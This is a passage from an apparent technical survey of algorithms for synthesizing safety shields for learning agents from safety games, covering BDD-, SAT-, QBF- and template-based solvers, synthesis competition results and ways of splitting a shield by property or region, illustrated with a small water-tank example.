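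AbsSynthe begins with only three facts about each state: whether it is the initial state, whether the solver has already found it to be lost, and whether the game might reach it. It then reveals one latch at a time, giving priority to latches whose next value depends on those already visible. It also keeps results from each attempt, such as states that are certainly lost and environment moves that cannot lead to a win. In the worst case, it reveals every latch and ends up with the original game.

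This approach saves less work for a shield than for a yes-or-no answer. AbsSynthe can stop once it has determined who wins from the initial state, but the most permissive shield needs the whole winning region. AbsSynthe finds that region with an ordinary fixed-point computation on the full game, starting from the states it has not yet ruled out. In the weather example, this would reintroduce the 20 hidden bits. A designer could instead build a safe but less permissive shield from the coarser game in which the environment chooses.

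The competitions allow a fairly direct comparison of these options. The table combines the 2016 results with those in *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2019), which cover another 234 benchmarks with the same time limit. Each row compares two versions of one solver on the same benchmarks.

| Change | Solver | Year | Solved without | Solved with |
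|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version of the BDD package | Simple BDD Solver | 2016 | 163 | 175 |
| Coarser game that overestimates the agent | Simple BDD Solver | 2016 | 164 | 175 |
| Coarser game that overestimates the agent | Simple BDD Solver | 2018 | 161 | 165 |
| Both kinds of coarser game | Simple BDD Solver | 2016 | 164 | 167 |
| Both kinds of coarser game | Simple BDD Solver | 2018 | 161 | 159 |
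| Abstraction | AbsSynthe | 2016 | 145 | 149 |
| Abstraction and separate sub-games | AbsSynthe | 2016 | 145 | 159 |

No change added more than 14 solved benchmarks, and updating the BDD package helped about as much as the best form of abstraction. In 2018, the version of Simple BDD Solver with both kinds of coarser game solved fewer benchmarks than the plain version, but it solved four that no other competing single-core configuration did. Combining methods helped more. In 2016, AbsSynthe solved 181 benchmarks by running four different algorithms in parallel.

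Brenguier and colleagues suggest two reasons why abstraction did not help more in their tests. A circuit file is a flat list of gates, which hides which details belong together. Their benchmarks also consisted mostly of control logic, whereas abstraction tends to work better on systems that process data. Shield models often come from a designer who knows which details belong together, so abstraction might help more with them, but these competitions did not test that. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) continues the research on abstraction for safety games.

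### Newer BDD packages

Recent packages mainly reduce the memory that diagrams need or make better use of disks. XBDD, by Gan and colleagues, lets functions share nodes if they differ only in which inputs are negated. Each edge stores a list of the inputs to negate. On nine standard circuits, XBDD used up to 93% fewer nodes than CUDD, the package that the BDD-based competition tools use, and 39% to 77% as much memory. It took between 24% less and 41% more time than CUDD.

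It is hard to predict from these tests how much XBDD would help a game solver, because Gan and colleagues switched variable reordering off and only built diagrams for circuits, without solving any games. In their most dramatic example, XBDD reduces a diagram from exponential to linear size, but an ordinary BDD is also linear if the order alternates between the two groups of variables.

Adiar, the package that Sølvsten and van de Pol extend, stores diagrams on disk and processes them level by level so that it can read and write data in large blocks. With plenty of memory, it took about 13 times as long as BuDDy to compute 12 large sets of successor states, but it slowed down by only 23% with far less memory than BuDDy needed. Adiar could therefore complete some computations that would otherwise run out of memory, though it cannot prevent exponential growth. It is a poor choice for small diagrams.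 On 149 ordinary model-checking tasks, it took about an hour in total, compared with 44 seconds for BuDDy.

The same experiments suggest that the choice among conventional packages matters too, since BuDDy computed the 12 sets in less than a fifth of CUDD's time. However, these runs used a fixed variable order, so they provide little evidence about reordering, which takes up much of a game solver's time. Parallel computation has also been difficult to exploit because, as of 2014, no parallel BDD package supported all the features that the competition tools relied on.

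### Which shield models suit BDDs

Local movement keeps diagrams small. If a robot moves at most one cell per step, each coordinate changes by at most one, and the diagram for this rule grows in proportion to the number of bits if current and next bits alternate in the variable order. The diagram for adding a speed to a position is also small under a suitable order, but a bad order makes it large. An adder with a bad order in the tests by Gan and colleagues took 327,677 nodes in both packages.

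Braking is harder to model because the distance a vehicle needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. Squaring, like multiplication, makes the diagram grow exponentially with the number of bits. This may be manageable if the model records speed in only a few bits, but a finer scale quickly makes the diagram much larger.

Many moving objects can make a diagram large because any two of them may collide. Suppose a shield must keep all agents in different cells, and the variable order lists the first bit of every agent's position, then the second bit, and so on. At each stage, the diagram must track which agents still agree on all the bits so far. There are 15 ways to group four agents and 115,975 ways to group ten. Listing all of one agent's bits before the next agent's avoids this, but the diagram must then track which cells are occupied.

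The 2014 competition included a game of this kind in which a robot had to avoid a single moving obstacle on a square grid. The obstacle could usually move only every second step, but had a limited number of extra moves. The tools could decide who wins on grids of up to 96 by 96 cells, with about 85 million combinations of positions, but not on grids of 128 by 128. None produced a controller circuit for the 24 by 24 grid or any larger one. A shield doesn't need such a circuit, since it can use the diagram of the permissive relation directly.

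Models of physical systems can be too large even before solving begins. For the 2018 competition, Jacobs and colleagues received finite-state models of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep balanced upright. They left out the whole set because some of the models took more than 20 minutes to translate into other input formats.

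## SAT, QBF and invariant-based solvers

The BDD for a multiplier grows large under every variable order, but a list of clauses describing the same circuit grows only in proportion to its number of gates. A clause joins Boolean variables or their negations, called literals, with "or", and a SAT solver decides whether some assignment makes every clause in a list true. Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl (2013), in *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs*, used SAT solvers to compute winning regions without BDDs. A SAT solver returns one solution at a time, whereas a BDD operation handles a whole set of states, so a solver-based method needs a way to get from one losing state to many.

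### Learning the winning region clause by clause

The algorithm begins with the guess that the agent can stay safe from every safe state, and then corrects the guess. A list of clauses $F$ describes the current candidate for the winning region. One SAT solver works for the environment and another for the agent. The environment moves first. Each round goes as follows:

1. The environment's solver looks for a state in $F$, an environment move and an agent action that together lead out of $F$. If there are none, $F$ is the winning region and the algorithm stops.
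2. The agent's solver takes this state and this environment move and looks for an action that stays inside $F$.
3. If it finds no such action, the state is lost. The algorithm drops literals from the description of the state for as long as the same environment move forces an exit from every matching state in $F$. It then adds a clause to $F$ that excludes all the matching states.
4. If it does find an action, the environment's move was useless in that state. The algorithm adds this pair of state and move, generalized in the same way, to a list $U$ of pairs that the environment's solver must not try again.

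With $T$ for the transition relation, the query in step 1 is

$$F(s)\wedge U(s,e)\wedge T(s,a,e,s')\wedge \neg F(s').$$

The basic algorithm empties $U$ whenever $F$ shrinks, because a move that could not force the agent out of the old $F$ may force it out of the smaller one.

For the small tank with levels 0 to 7, $F$ starts with two clauses, $x_2\vee x_1\vee x_0$ and $\neg x_2\vee\neg x_1\vee\neg x_0$, which exclude levels 0 and 7. Suppose the environment's solver first finds level 6 with the valve locked open and an inflow of 2. The agent has to leave the valve open, so the tank overflows and the state is losing. The algorithm can drop $x_0$ from the state's description, since this only adds level 7, which $F$ already excludes. It can't also drop $x_1$, because the description would then match level 4, where an inflow of 2 is harmless. The new clause is $\neg x_2\vee\neg x_1\vee\neg v\vee\neg\mathit{lock}$.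 Two more rounds remove level 5 with the valve locked open and level 1 with the valve locked closed. $F$ now has five clauses, which describe exactly the 21 states of the winning region.

The algorithm must still show that no other state is lost. The environment's solver might return level 1 with a closed, unlocked valve and an outflow of 1, which would empty the tank if the agent did nothing. The agent's solver then finds a countermove, which is to open the valve. This move also works for any unlocked valve at levels 1 to 3 as long as the environment's bit $e_1$ is 0, so one entry in $U$ rules out 12 combinations of state and move. After some more rounds like this, the environment's solver finds no more candidates.

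Generalization helps little in this small game, where each new clause removes a single state from $F$. If the state also contained the 20 weather bits from the earlier example and they did not affect a particular loss, the algorithm could drop all 20 and remove about a million states with one clause.

A SAT solver works much faster on a series of similar queries if each query only adds clauses to the previous one, because it can keep its learned clauses. The part $\neg F(s')$ prevents this because it gets weaker as $F$ gets stronger. Bloem and colleagues therefore use an older copy of $F$ in that part and update it only when the environment's solver finds no more exits from the current set into the states outside the old copy. They report that this helped a great deal.

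The candidate is too large until the algorithm's last round, so a shield built from an unfinished run would permit actions that lead to lost states. A run that hits its time limit therefore gives the designer nothing usable. The search for lost states also needs another "for all" if the shield has to check an action before the environment moves. If there are only a few actions, as for the tank's valve, the program can write out the condition for each one. Otherwise, the designer can again use an extra latch for the agent's choice.

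### The version with quantified formulas

A QBF solver accepts formulas with "for all" and "there exists", so a single query can replace the exchange between the two SAT solvers:

$$\exists s,e\ \forall a\ \exists s'\ \ F(s)\wedge T(s,a,e,s')\wedge\neg F(s').$$

Every solution contains a lost state. The algorithm tries to drop the literals that describe this state one by one, each time using another QBF query to check that the agent cannot stay inside $F$ from any state that matches the remaining literals. In this check, the environment may use a different move in each matching state, whereas the SAT version uses the same move in all of them, so the QBF version can sometimes remove more states with a clause.

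An older QBF method encodes the whole fixed-point computation as one growing formula. After $n$ rounds, the formula contains $n$ copies of the transition relation and $2n$ quantifier alternations. The learning algorithm checks only one step ahead from its current candidate, so each query is much simpler, but it needs more queries.

Bloem and colleagues found the SAT version faster than the QBF version on all their benchmark classes except adders and multipliers. They suggest this is because the QBF solvers of the time could not reuse results from earlier queries or report which literals made a query unsatisfiable.

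They also let the algorithm remove winning states that the agent could never reach from an initial state. This allows shorter clauses and made the computation more than ten times faster on some benchmarks. A shield should block as little as possible, and removing these states does not make it more restrictive if the agent always starts from one of the declared initial states. This follows because their proof covers every state that the agent can reach while staying in some winning set inside the current candidate, and the states reachable under the most permissive shield form such a set. If training sometimes starts elsewhere, or an operator switches the shield on in the middle of a run, the solver may have removed the current state. The designer can avoid this by declaring all such states as initial.

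### Working forwards from the initial state

The learning algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states and may spend a lot of time on states the agent will never visit. Another family of methods starts from the initial state. These methods are based on IC3, a model-checking algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011 for systems without an opponent.

IC3 keeps a sequence of clause lists called frames. Frame $i$ contains every state reachable in at most $i$ steps, and usually many others. If the last frame contains a state that can lead to an error state in one step, IC3 tries to exclude it by checking whether any state in the previous frame leads to it. If none does, IC3 generalizes the state to a clause and adds the clause to the frame. Otherwise, IC3 has to exclude the predecessor first. A chain of predecessors that goes back to an initial state is a real violation.

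When the last frame no longer contains dangerous states, IC3 adds a new frame and copies into it every clause that still holds one step later. Once two neighbouring frames are equal, they form an invariant, a set of safe states that includes the initial states and that the system cannot leave. Each query involves at most one step of the system.

*Solving Games Using Incremental Induction* (Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider, 2013) applies this idea to games. According to Bloem and colleagues, the method determines the rank of the initial state, which is the number of steps the environment needs to force an error. In the tank, level 5 with the valve locked open has rank 1, and states in the winning region have no finite rank. For each number of steps, the method keeps a set that includes every state of at most that rank. If it can't determine a state's rank from these sets, it examines the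 state's successors first.

These sets may also contain states that are not lost, so the states outside them may not cover the whole winning region. When the sets stop changing, a shield built from the states outside them is safe, but it may block actions unnecessarily.

A third approach plays out the game for a limited number of steps. Writing a long game as one QBF would again produce many alternations, so *Solving Games without Controllable Predecessor* (Narodytska, Legg et al., 2014) builds a game tree that contains only the opponent's most useful moves. One player's solver finds a strategy that beats all the replies in the tree so far. The other player's solver then looks for a new reply that defeats this strategy and adds it to the tree. This repeats until one solver cannot find an answer to the other.

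In a two-step game that starts at level 3 with the valve closed and unlocked, the agent's solver might first propose opening the valve and leaving it open. The environment's solver can counter with an inflow of 2 in both steps, which raises the level to 5 and then to 7. The agent's solver then looks for a plan that is safe against this inflow and proposes keeping the valve closed. With this plan the level can fall to 1 at worst, so the environment's solver finds no counterexample. The tree contains only one of the 16 possible sequences of environment moves (two steps with two bits each).

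A strategy that wins for two steps may still lose at the third. In *A SAT-Based Counterexample Guided Method for Unbounded Synthesis*, Legg, Narodytska and Ryzhyk (2016) extended the method to games of unlimited length and implemented it in the tool TermiteSAT. When a SAT solver proves that the opponent has no reply, a program can extract an interpolant from the proof. This is a formula about the game's states that usually applies to far more than the state in question. TermiteSAT uses interpolants to approximate the set of winning states. It never computes the full set, as Jacobs and colleagues note in their report on the 2016 synthesis competition, and the most permissive shield would require the full set.

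### Searching for an invariant directly

A safe shield can be built from any set $W$ of safe states that includes all initial states and from which the agent can always force the next state back into $W$, even if $W$ is not the whole winning region. The shield allows an action only if all possible successors lie in $W$, and the agent always has at least one such action. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) calls such a set a "winning area" and notes that the winning region is the largest one.

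Bloem and colleagues search for such a set with a template, a list of $N$ clauses whose contents are still open. For each clause, one Boolean parameter determines whether the clause is used. Two more for each state variable determine whether the variable appears in it and whether it appears negated. With $n$ state variables this makes $2Nn+N$ parameters. A single QBF query then asks for parameter values $k$ that satisfy all three conditions:

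$$\exists k\ \forall s,e\ \exists a,s'\ \ (I(s)\rightarrow W_k(s))\wedge(W_k(s)\rightarrow \mathit{safe}(s))\wedge\bigl(W_k(s)\rightarrow T(s,a,e,s')\wedge W_k(s')\bigr).$$

The program begins with $N=1$ and doubles $N$ whenever the query has no solution.

One or two clauses are not enough for the small tank, because they would be needed to exclude levels 0 and 7, leaving none for the locked valves. Four clauses with 44 parameters suffice. One solution keeps the level between 1 and 5, allows a valve to be locked open only at level 3 or below, and allows a valve to be locked closed only at level 2 or above. This set has 17 states. The full winning region has 21 states but takes five clauses to describe, so a search that stops at four clauses misses part of it.

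The shield for the 17-state set allows 18 state-action pairs, while the most permissive shield allows 24. Both are equally safe, but the first gives the agent a choice in only one state (level 3 with the valve open and unlocked) instead of three, and it keeps the tank from ever reaching level 6.

Designers can reduce the loss by combining several invariants. The union of two sets that meet the conditions also meets them, because the agent can stay within whichever set contains its current state. Each intermediate union therefore gives a safe shield, unlike the learning algorithm's unfinished candidate.

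Consulting a shield in clause form takes more computation than following a path through a BDD. To check an action, the system has to evaluate the clauses for every state that might follow. This is trivial for the tank, which has at most four environment moves. With 40 bits of environment input, the system could not enumerate all the possible inputs and would have to call a SAT solver at each step, and the solver's running time is hard to predict.

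### Results against BDD-based solvers

In experiments by Bloem and colleagues, with limits of 10,000 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory, the best method depended on the kind of circuit. The BDD-based tool failed even on small barrel shifters, which move the bits of a word by a variable number of places, because it could not build the transition relation. Almost all the SAT- and QBF-based methods solved them in a fraction of a second. The template method was quick on adders and multipliers, where two clauses or fewer describe a suitable set.

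On a family of buffer controllers, BDDs were much faster than the SAT-based methods, and templates failed completely. Even for the smallest buffer, the learning algorithm produced a winning region with 124 clauses, which simplification reduced to 111. A template with 100 clauses has 4,300 parameters for this buffer, far more than the QBF solver could handle.

How an engineer writes the model can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Morgenstern and colleagues reported solving two large bus and buffer controllers in under ten seconds. When Bloem and colleagues reimplemented the method, it ran orders of magnitude slower than their new methods on their own versions of these benchmarks. When they translated the original versions instead, most of the methods, including the reimplementation, needed about a second.

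The annual synthesis competition tested these methods on a wider range of problems. Könighofer and Seidl's tool Demiurge implements the learning and template algorithms. The table shows how many benchmarks each kind of tool solved on a single processor core. The last column counts benchmarks that one SAT- or QBF-based configuration solved and no other competing configuration did.

| Year | Benchmarks | Time limit | Best BDD-based tool | Demiurge | TermiteSAT | Solved by one SAT- or QBF-based configuration only |
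|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 569 | 5,000 s | 542 | 359 (learning), 121 (templates) | – | 7 |
| 2016 | 234 | 3,600 s | 175 | 129 | 97 | 10 |
| 2018 | 234 | 3,600 s | 165 | 125 | – | 18 |

BDD-based tools clearly won each time, but they failed on problems that the others could solve. The template method solved all seven such problems in 2014, including the multipliers of sizes 12 to 16. In 2018, Jacobs and colleagues found 24 benchmarks that no single-core tool could solve. Together, these tools therefore solved 210 benchmarks, 45 more than the best of them alone. Anyone whose shield computation fails with one solver has good reason to try another kind.

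A version of TermiteSAT won among solvers using four cores in 2018, solving 179 benchmarks. It also runs Simple BDD Solver and gives it the states that the SAT-based algorithm has already decided. This exchange probably contributes little, since in 2016 the combination solved 180 benchmarks with it and 179 without it. In 2018, Demiurge solved 160 benchmarks, by then using three SAT-based methods in parallel. Bloem and colleagues had measured speedup factors mostly between 2 and 37 for an earlier parallel version of Demiurge on bus and buffer controllers. However, Jacobs and colleagues report that the parallel version solved 324 benchmarks in the 2014 competition, 35 fewer than the single-core one.

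BDDs did better on the benchmarks closest to typical shields. In 2014, Demiurge's learning algorithm solved only one of the 16 games in which a robot avoids a moving obstacle and one of the 15 about robot arms on an assembly line. In 2018 it was still far behind on both, and on games about washing tanks that share pipes. It was strongest on load balancers, one family of buffers, and circuits from a hardware verification contest. The agent controls at most eight inputs in the contest circuits, so these games are close to ordinary verification. This may be why SAT solvers do well on them.

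Demiurge has an advantage when a shield needs a fixed strategy to replace unsafe actions. In 2016, its controller circuits were often less than a tenth the size of the smallest ones from BDD-based tools.

These figures are dated, since Demiurge entered in 2018 with the same version as in previous years. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, still list safety specifications among the three input formats for the editions up to 2021. They also report that some older, unmaintained tools dropped out in 2019, when the competition moved to a new computing platform. By contrast, *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) covers only tracks for linear temporal logic, its variant for finite runs, and parity games, which are more general than safety games and can also express liveness.

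The programme of the SYNT 2026 workshop includes the competition's 2026 results and a paper by Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, *Natural Synthesis: Outperforming Reactive Synthesis Tools with Large Reasoning Models*. If a language model generated a candidate invariant for a shield, a solver could check the three conditions without searching for the invariant.

### Partial observation

An agent with incomplete information must choose the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart. The winning region then consists of belief supports, which are sets of states that the agent cannot yet rule out. There can be exponentially many of them. If the agent in the small tank sees the valve and the lock but not the level, there are $4\times(2^8-1)=1{,}020$ belief supports instead of 32 states. With 1,024 levels, the number of belief supports would have more than 300 digits.

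*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2021) computes such regions with a SAT solver. POMDPs are Markov decision processes in which the agent receives observations, not the state itself. The property enforced is somewhat stronger than safety, because the agent must never enter a bad state and also reach a goal with probability 1.

The algorithm enlarges the region step by step. A SAT solver looks for a simple policy that succeeds from some belief support, and the algorithm adds the belief supports from which this policy wins. Later policies only have to lead into the region found so far, so simple policies can combine into a complicated one. Each intermediate region is sound, so a designer can stop the computation early and use the result to restrict a learning agent, though the agent then has less freedom than with the full region. Junges and colleagues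 also present a version based on decision diagrams.

### Numbers without a fixed range

Boolean solvers need numbers with a fixed range and precision, such as the tank's three-bit level. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends shields to rules about integers and real numbers of any size. It builds on SMT solvers, which decide formulas that contain arithmetic as well as Boolean logic.

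The method replaces each comparison between numbers with a Boolean variable. It uses an SMT solver to determine which combinations of true and false comparisons the agent can bring about, depending on the values the environment chooses, and adds this information to the specification. An ordinary Boolean synthesis tool can then solve the game. During operation, the shield evaluates the comparisons for the agent's proposed values. If those values break a rule, the shield uses an SMT solver to find values that satisfy the required combination of comparisons.

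Whether a shield exists can depend on whether the variables are real or integer. If one rule requires an inflow of more than 1 litre and another an inflow of less than 2, a valve with continuous settings can satisfy both by delivering 1.5 litres, but a valve with whole-litre settings cannot. A translation that treated the two comparisons as unrelated Boolean variables would lose this distinction.

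The number of comparisons limits the method. With $n$ comparisons there are up to $2^n$ combinations of truth values, and each environment value may leave the agent a different set of these combinations, so there can be up to $2^{2^n}$ cases to distinguish. This bound is 256 for three comparisons and more than four billion for five, although most of these sets will be impossible in a given specification. Rules that carry unbounded numbers from one step to the next are a more fundamental problem, because they can describe arbitrary computer programs, so no algorithm can solve all such games.

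If the environment can win from the start, no shield exists, and the designer must find out which rule or assumption is at fault. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by writing out the rules for a limited number of steps and searching for environment values that leave the agent no legal response. The simplest explanation is a fixed sequence of values that defeats the agent whatever it does. In other explanations, the environment's values depend on the agent's earlier actions.

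### Invariants from a simple backup program

An invariant is easier to find if the designer also fixes how the agent will stay inside it. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) start from a trained neural network and search for a much simpler program that imitates it. They then look for an invariant that proves the program safe. If the proof fails for some initial states, they use these states as counterexamples and synthesize another program to cover them.

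The neural network still controls the system during operation. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state and uses the program's action instead if that state would lie outside the invariant.

The 17-state set for the small tank is an invariant of a short program that opens the valve at level 1, closes it at level 4 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. To verify this, a solver only has to check one action per state, so the third condition no longer needs a "there exists" for the agent's choice. However, the shield depends on the quality of the program, because the invariant excludes any state from which the program would fail, even if a better controller could keep the tank safe from there.

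## Splitting one shield by property or by region

The solvers described so far treat the safety game as one problem. A designer can instead split it into smaller games, for example one for each safety property or each region of a map, and solve them separately. Each game produces a local shield, and the system allows an action only if all the local shields allow it. The smaller games can be much easier to solve, but the local shields can conflict and leave the agent with no allowed action.

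### Intersecting two shields

Most specifications are lists of rules. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), the proposal that Alshiekh and colleagues adapted for learning agents, defines a specification as a set of properties that must all hold. With $A_i(s)$ for the actions that the most permissive shield for property $i$ allows in state $s$, the combined shield allows

$$A(s) = A_1(s) \cap A_2(s) \cap \dots \cap A_n(s).$$

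The small tank has safe levels 1 to 6 and a valve that stays locked for one step after each switch. Its safety rule consists of two properties, "never overflow" and "never run dry". The overflow shield allows the agent to open a closed, unlocked valve only at level 2 or below, and to leave an unlocked valve open only at level 4 or below. The run-dry shield allows the agent to leave an unlocked valve closed only at level 2 or above, and to close an open, unlocked valve only at level 3 or above. In this case, the intersection of the two shields allows exactly the same 24 state-action pairs as the most permissive shield for the whole tank.

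The intersection of the local shields allows every action that the joint shield would allow, because a strategy that satisfies every property also satisfies each one separately. However, it can also allow actions that the joint shield would block, because each local shield is computed as if the agent could later use any action that is safe for that shield's own property, even if another local shield blocks that action.

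### When the intersection leaves no action

Now suppose the safe levels are only 1 to 4. Each property still has a shield, because the agent can avoid an overflow by closing the valve and leaving it closed, and it can avoid running dry by leaving the valve open. The table shows the actions that both shields allow.

| Valve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, unlocked | none | close | close | close |
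| Open, unlocked | open | open | close | close |
| Closed, locked | lost | close | close | close |
| Open, locked | open | open | lost | lost |

At level 1 with an unlocked closed valve, the run-dry shield forbids leaving the valve closed because the level might fall to 0. The overflow shield forbids opening it because the level might rise to 3 with the valve locked open, and then to 5. Both shields are correct, so the agent has no safe action.

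The solver therefore has to treat the intersection as a new safety game and remove the states from which the agent might get stuck. The game starts with the 13 states that neither local shield has given up as lost:

1. The solver removes level 1 with an unlocked closed valve, which leaves 12 states.
2. At level 2 with a closed valve, locked or not, the level may fall to 1 and lead to the state just removed. Ten states are left.
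3. At level 3 with a closed valve, the level may fall to 2. If the valve is open and unlocked at level 3, the agent has to close it, and the level may again fall to 2. Seven states are left.
4. At level 4, every allowed action closes the valve or leaves it closed, and the level may fall to 3. At levels 1 and 2 with an open valve, the agent has to leave it open, and the level may rise to 3. The solver removes all seven states.

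No states remain, so no joint shield exists. Another way to see this is that if the level always rises by 2 when the valve is open and falls by 1 when it is closed, the agent breaks a rule within six steps from any safe level, whatever it does. The method of Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues from the previous section searches for fixed sequences of this kind.

Adding one safe level fixes the problem. With safe levels 1 to 5, the two shields leave at least one action in each of 17 states, so the solver has nothing to remove.

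Corsi and colleagues prove that this two-stage procedure is correct in general. A controller that never gets stuck is safe for two properties together if and only if it uses only actions from the intersection of their most permissive shields. The joint shield is therefore the largest part of the intersection in which the agent never gets stuck.

The second stage is sometimes unnecessary. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021) gives conditions under which a program can solve the parts of a specification separately. No two parts may share an output (a variable that the agent controls), and combining any behaviours the parts allow must give a behaviour the whole specification allows. Specifications for two unconnected tanks, each with its own valve, meet these conditions. "Never overflow" and "never run dry" for a single tank do not, because both depend on the same valve.

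*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) proves that, for objectives that interact, under a condition called mutual safety-closure, every state in the intersection of the separate winning regions has a successor in that intersection, so the safety parts combine without dead ends. The shrunken tank shows why a condition like this is necessary.

A designer can also split a specification by mode, such as "filling" and "draining". *Efficient Reactive Synthesis Using Mode Decomposition* (2023) presents an algorithm that takes a designer-supplied list of modes and an initial condition for each, and produces a smaller specification per mode. If every smaller specification has a solution, these solutions combine into a solution for the original.

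### Finding the separate rules in a circuit

A program can split a specification only if it can tell the rules apart. According to *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023), Filiot and colleagues divided temporal-logic specifications into two parts in 2010 and computed the winning regions in parallel, and Ito and colleagues extended this to any number of parts in 2021. The rules in a formula are separate conjuncts, but the circuit files of the synthesis competition combine them all into a single error signal.

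Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, recover part of the lost structure. Their program traces the circuit backwards from the error signal and rewrites it as a disjunction $e_1 \vee e_2 \vee \dots \vee e_n$. Suppose the specification requires guarantees $G_1,\dots,G_m$ whenever the assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_k$ about the environment hold. An error then occurs if the assumptions hold and some guarantee fails:

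$$\bigvee_{j}\,(\neg G_j \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k).$$

Each term becomes the error signal of a separate sub-game. The program keeps only the variables that can affect this signal, directly or through the later values of other variables.

Splitting a shield by property makes the games much smaller if the rules concern different parts of the system. Ten small tanks have 50 state bits, but the bounds on one tank's level depend on only five of them. A rule that a pump can feed at most two open valves doesn't depend on the water levels, so its sub-game needs at most 20 bits. But the overflow and run-dry rules of a single tank depend on the same five bits, so splitting them doesn't make either game smaller.

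The program then solves every sub-game. If the agent can't win one of them, it can't win the whole game either, and the program stops. Otherwise, it combines the results with one of three algorithms:

- *Global aggregation* intersects all the local results and solves the whole game with a new error signal, which is on whenever the play leaves the intersection. The behaviour of the circuit outside the intersection no longer matters, so the BDD software can choose values there that make the diagrams smaller.
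- *Incremental aggregation* merges two sub-games at a time and solves each merged game before going on. It prefers pairs that share many latches, involve few latches in total and have a small diagram after the merger.
- *Back-and-forth* alternates between the whole game and the sub-games. It computes one round of losing states in the whole game and passes them down to the sub-games. A local state counts as lost if every global state that matches it is lost. If this changes a sub-game, the program solves it again and passes the result back up.

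All three compute every winning combination of state, environment move and agent action, so they produce the most permissive shield for an agent that moves second.

Brenguier and colleagues added the algorithms to their tool AbsSynthe and compared them with its ordinary fixed-point computation. The table shows how many benchmarks each version solved. For the first two families, they compared only global aggregation with the ordinary computation.

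| Family | Benchmarks | Ordinary | Global | Incremental | Back-and-forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 75 | 36 | 75 | – | – |
| Washing tanks | 256 | 132 | 152 | – | – |
| Load balancers | 68 | 38 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Buffer controllers | 46 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| AMBA bus controllers | 108 | 106 | 84 | 76 | 93 |

Splitting helped most with multiplying Boolean matrices, where each entry of the result depends on only one row and one column. The gain was much smaller for the washing tanks, which are closer to a typical shield problem. Each tank has its own rules for filling and emptying, but some tanks must not be full at the same time, and all share an indicator light.

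Splitting hurt performance on the bus controllers, possibly because their error signal has the form shown above, which puts all the assumptions in every sub-game. Each sub-game may then be nearly as hard to solve as the whole game, and the program has to solve many of them.

The program could split 351 of the 674 benchmarks in the full test set, into a median of 21 sub-games. The ordinary method solved 572 benchmarks, and the three new algorithms together solved another 20. Brenguier and colleagues conclude that it is often best to run all the algorithms in parallel. It is hard to predict from a circuit's size which of them will succeed. Among the buffer controllers, the largest circuit that some version solved had 22,662 latches, while the smallest that none solved had 590.

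Related methods reduce each part separately before combining the results. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), which deals with goals over finite runs, solves the game for each conjunct and merges all the states in which the environment wins into one. A joint strategy can use only states in which the agent wins, so the product of the reduced games preserves every such strategy.

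### Rules that become known only at run time

Corsi and colleagues use intersections for a different purpose, to shield a robot driving through unknown terrain. The robot sees obstacles only when they are close, so the rules change as it moves. It keeps a map of the visible square around it, which the coarsest version of their model divides into 20 × 20 cells. Any of these 400 cells may contain an obstacle, so computing a separate shield for every possible arrangement would require solving $2^{400}$ games in advance.

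They solve 400 games instead, one for each cell, in which the robot must avoid that cell. During operation, the system looks up the shields for the occupied cells, intersects their allowed actions and removes the states where the robot could get stuck. Removing these states is also a safety game, but it is smaller than the original because the solver can ignore every transition that a local shield has already ruled out. With fewer transitions, each round is faster, and the solver also tends to need fewer rounds.

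In this case, splitting reduces the number of games but not their size, because each of the 400 games still covers the whole visible square and every heading of the robot.

On a laptop-class processor, building the abstraction with the coarsest grid took 2 minutes and 12 seconds, and solving all the games took another minute. With the finest grid, each of these tasks took nine to ten minutes. Corsi and colleagues tested the shields on 70 random navigation problems. Combining the prepared shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than solving a new game at every step. However, the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to stop and wait for its shield.

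When the rules change, an action that is safe under the current shield may lead to a state where the next shield can't guarantee safety, because an obstacle has just come into view. Corsi and colleagues therefore surround the visible square with an imaginary fence that the robot must never touch. If the new shield doesn't cover the robot's current state, the system keeps using the old one, which can always keep the robot inside the old square. They prove that the robot then stays safe and always has an allowed action, provided the obstacles don't move. In their simulations, the robot sometimes made no progress towards its goal, though it stayed safe.

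A rule added during operation can also come too late. If the small tank starts with only the overflow shield, the agent may reach level 1 with the valve locked closed. Adding a run-dry shield at that point can't help, because the next step may empty the tank.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) states this limit explicitly for shields that enforce both safety and liveness. Its shields use strategy templates, which list the actions the agent must never take, those it must eventually stop taking and those it must keep returning to. To add a rule, the system combines its template with the existing ones, and the guarantee carries over as long as the current state is in the combined winning region. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives the algorithm for combining templates. If the templates don't conflict, the algorithm returns their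 conjunction. If they do, it solves the games again on a smaller graph, much as the solver had to for the shrunken tank.

Anand and colleagues point out that the winning region often doesn't shrink in robotics, where a robot can usually retrace its path to any place it may need to visit. A new goal is then achievable from every safe state. They computed their shields for game graphs with 68,000 to 2.2 million states, and report that the computation takes about an hour at the million-state scale.

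### Dividing a map into regions

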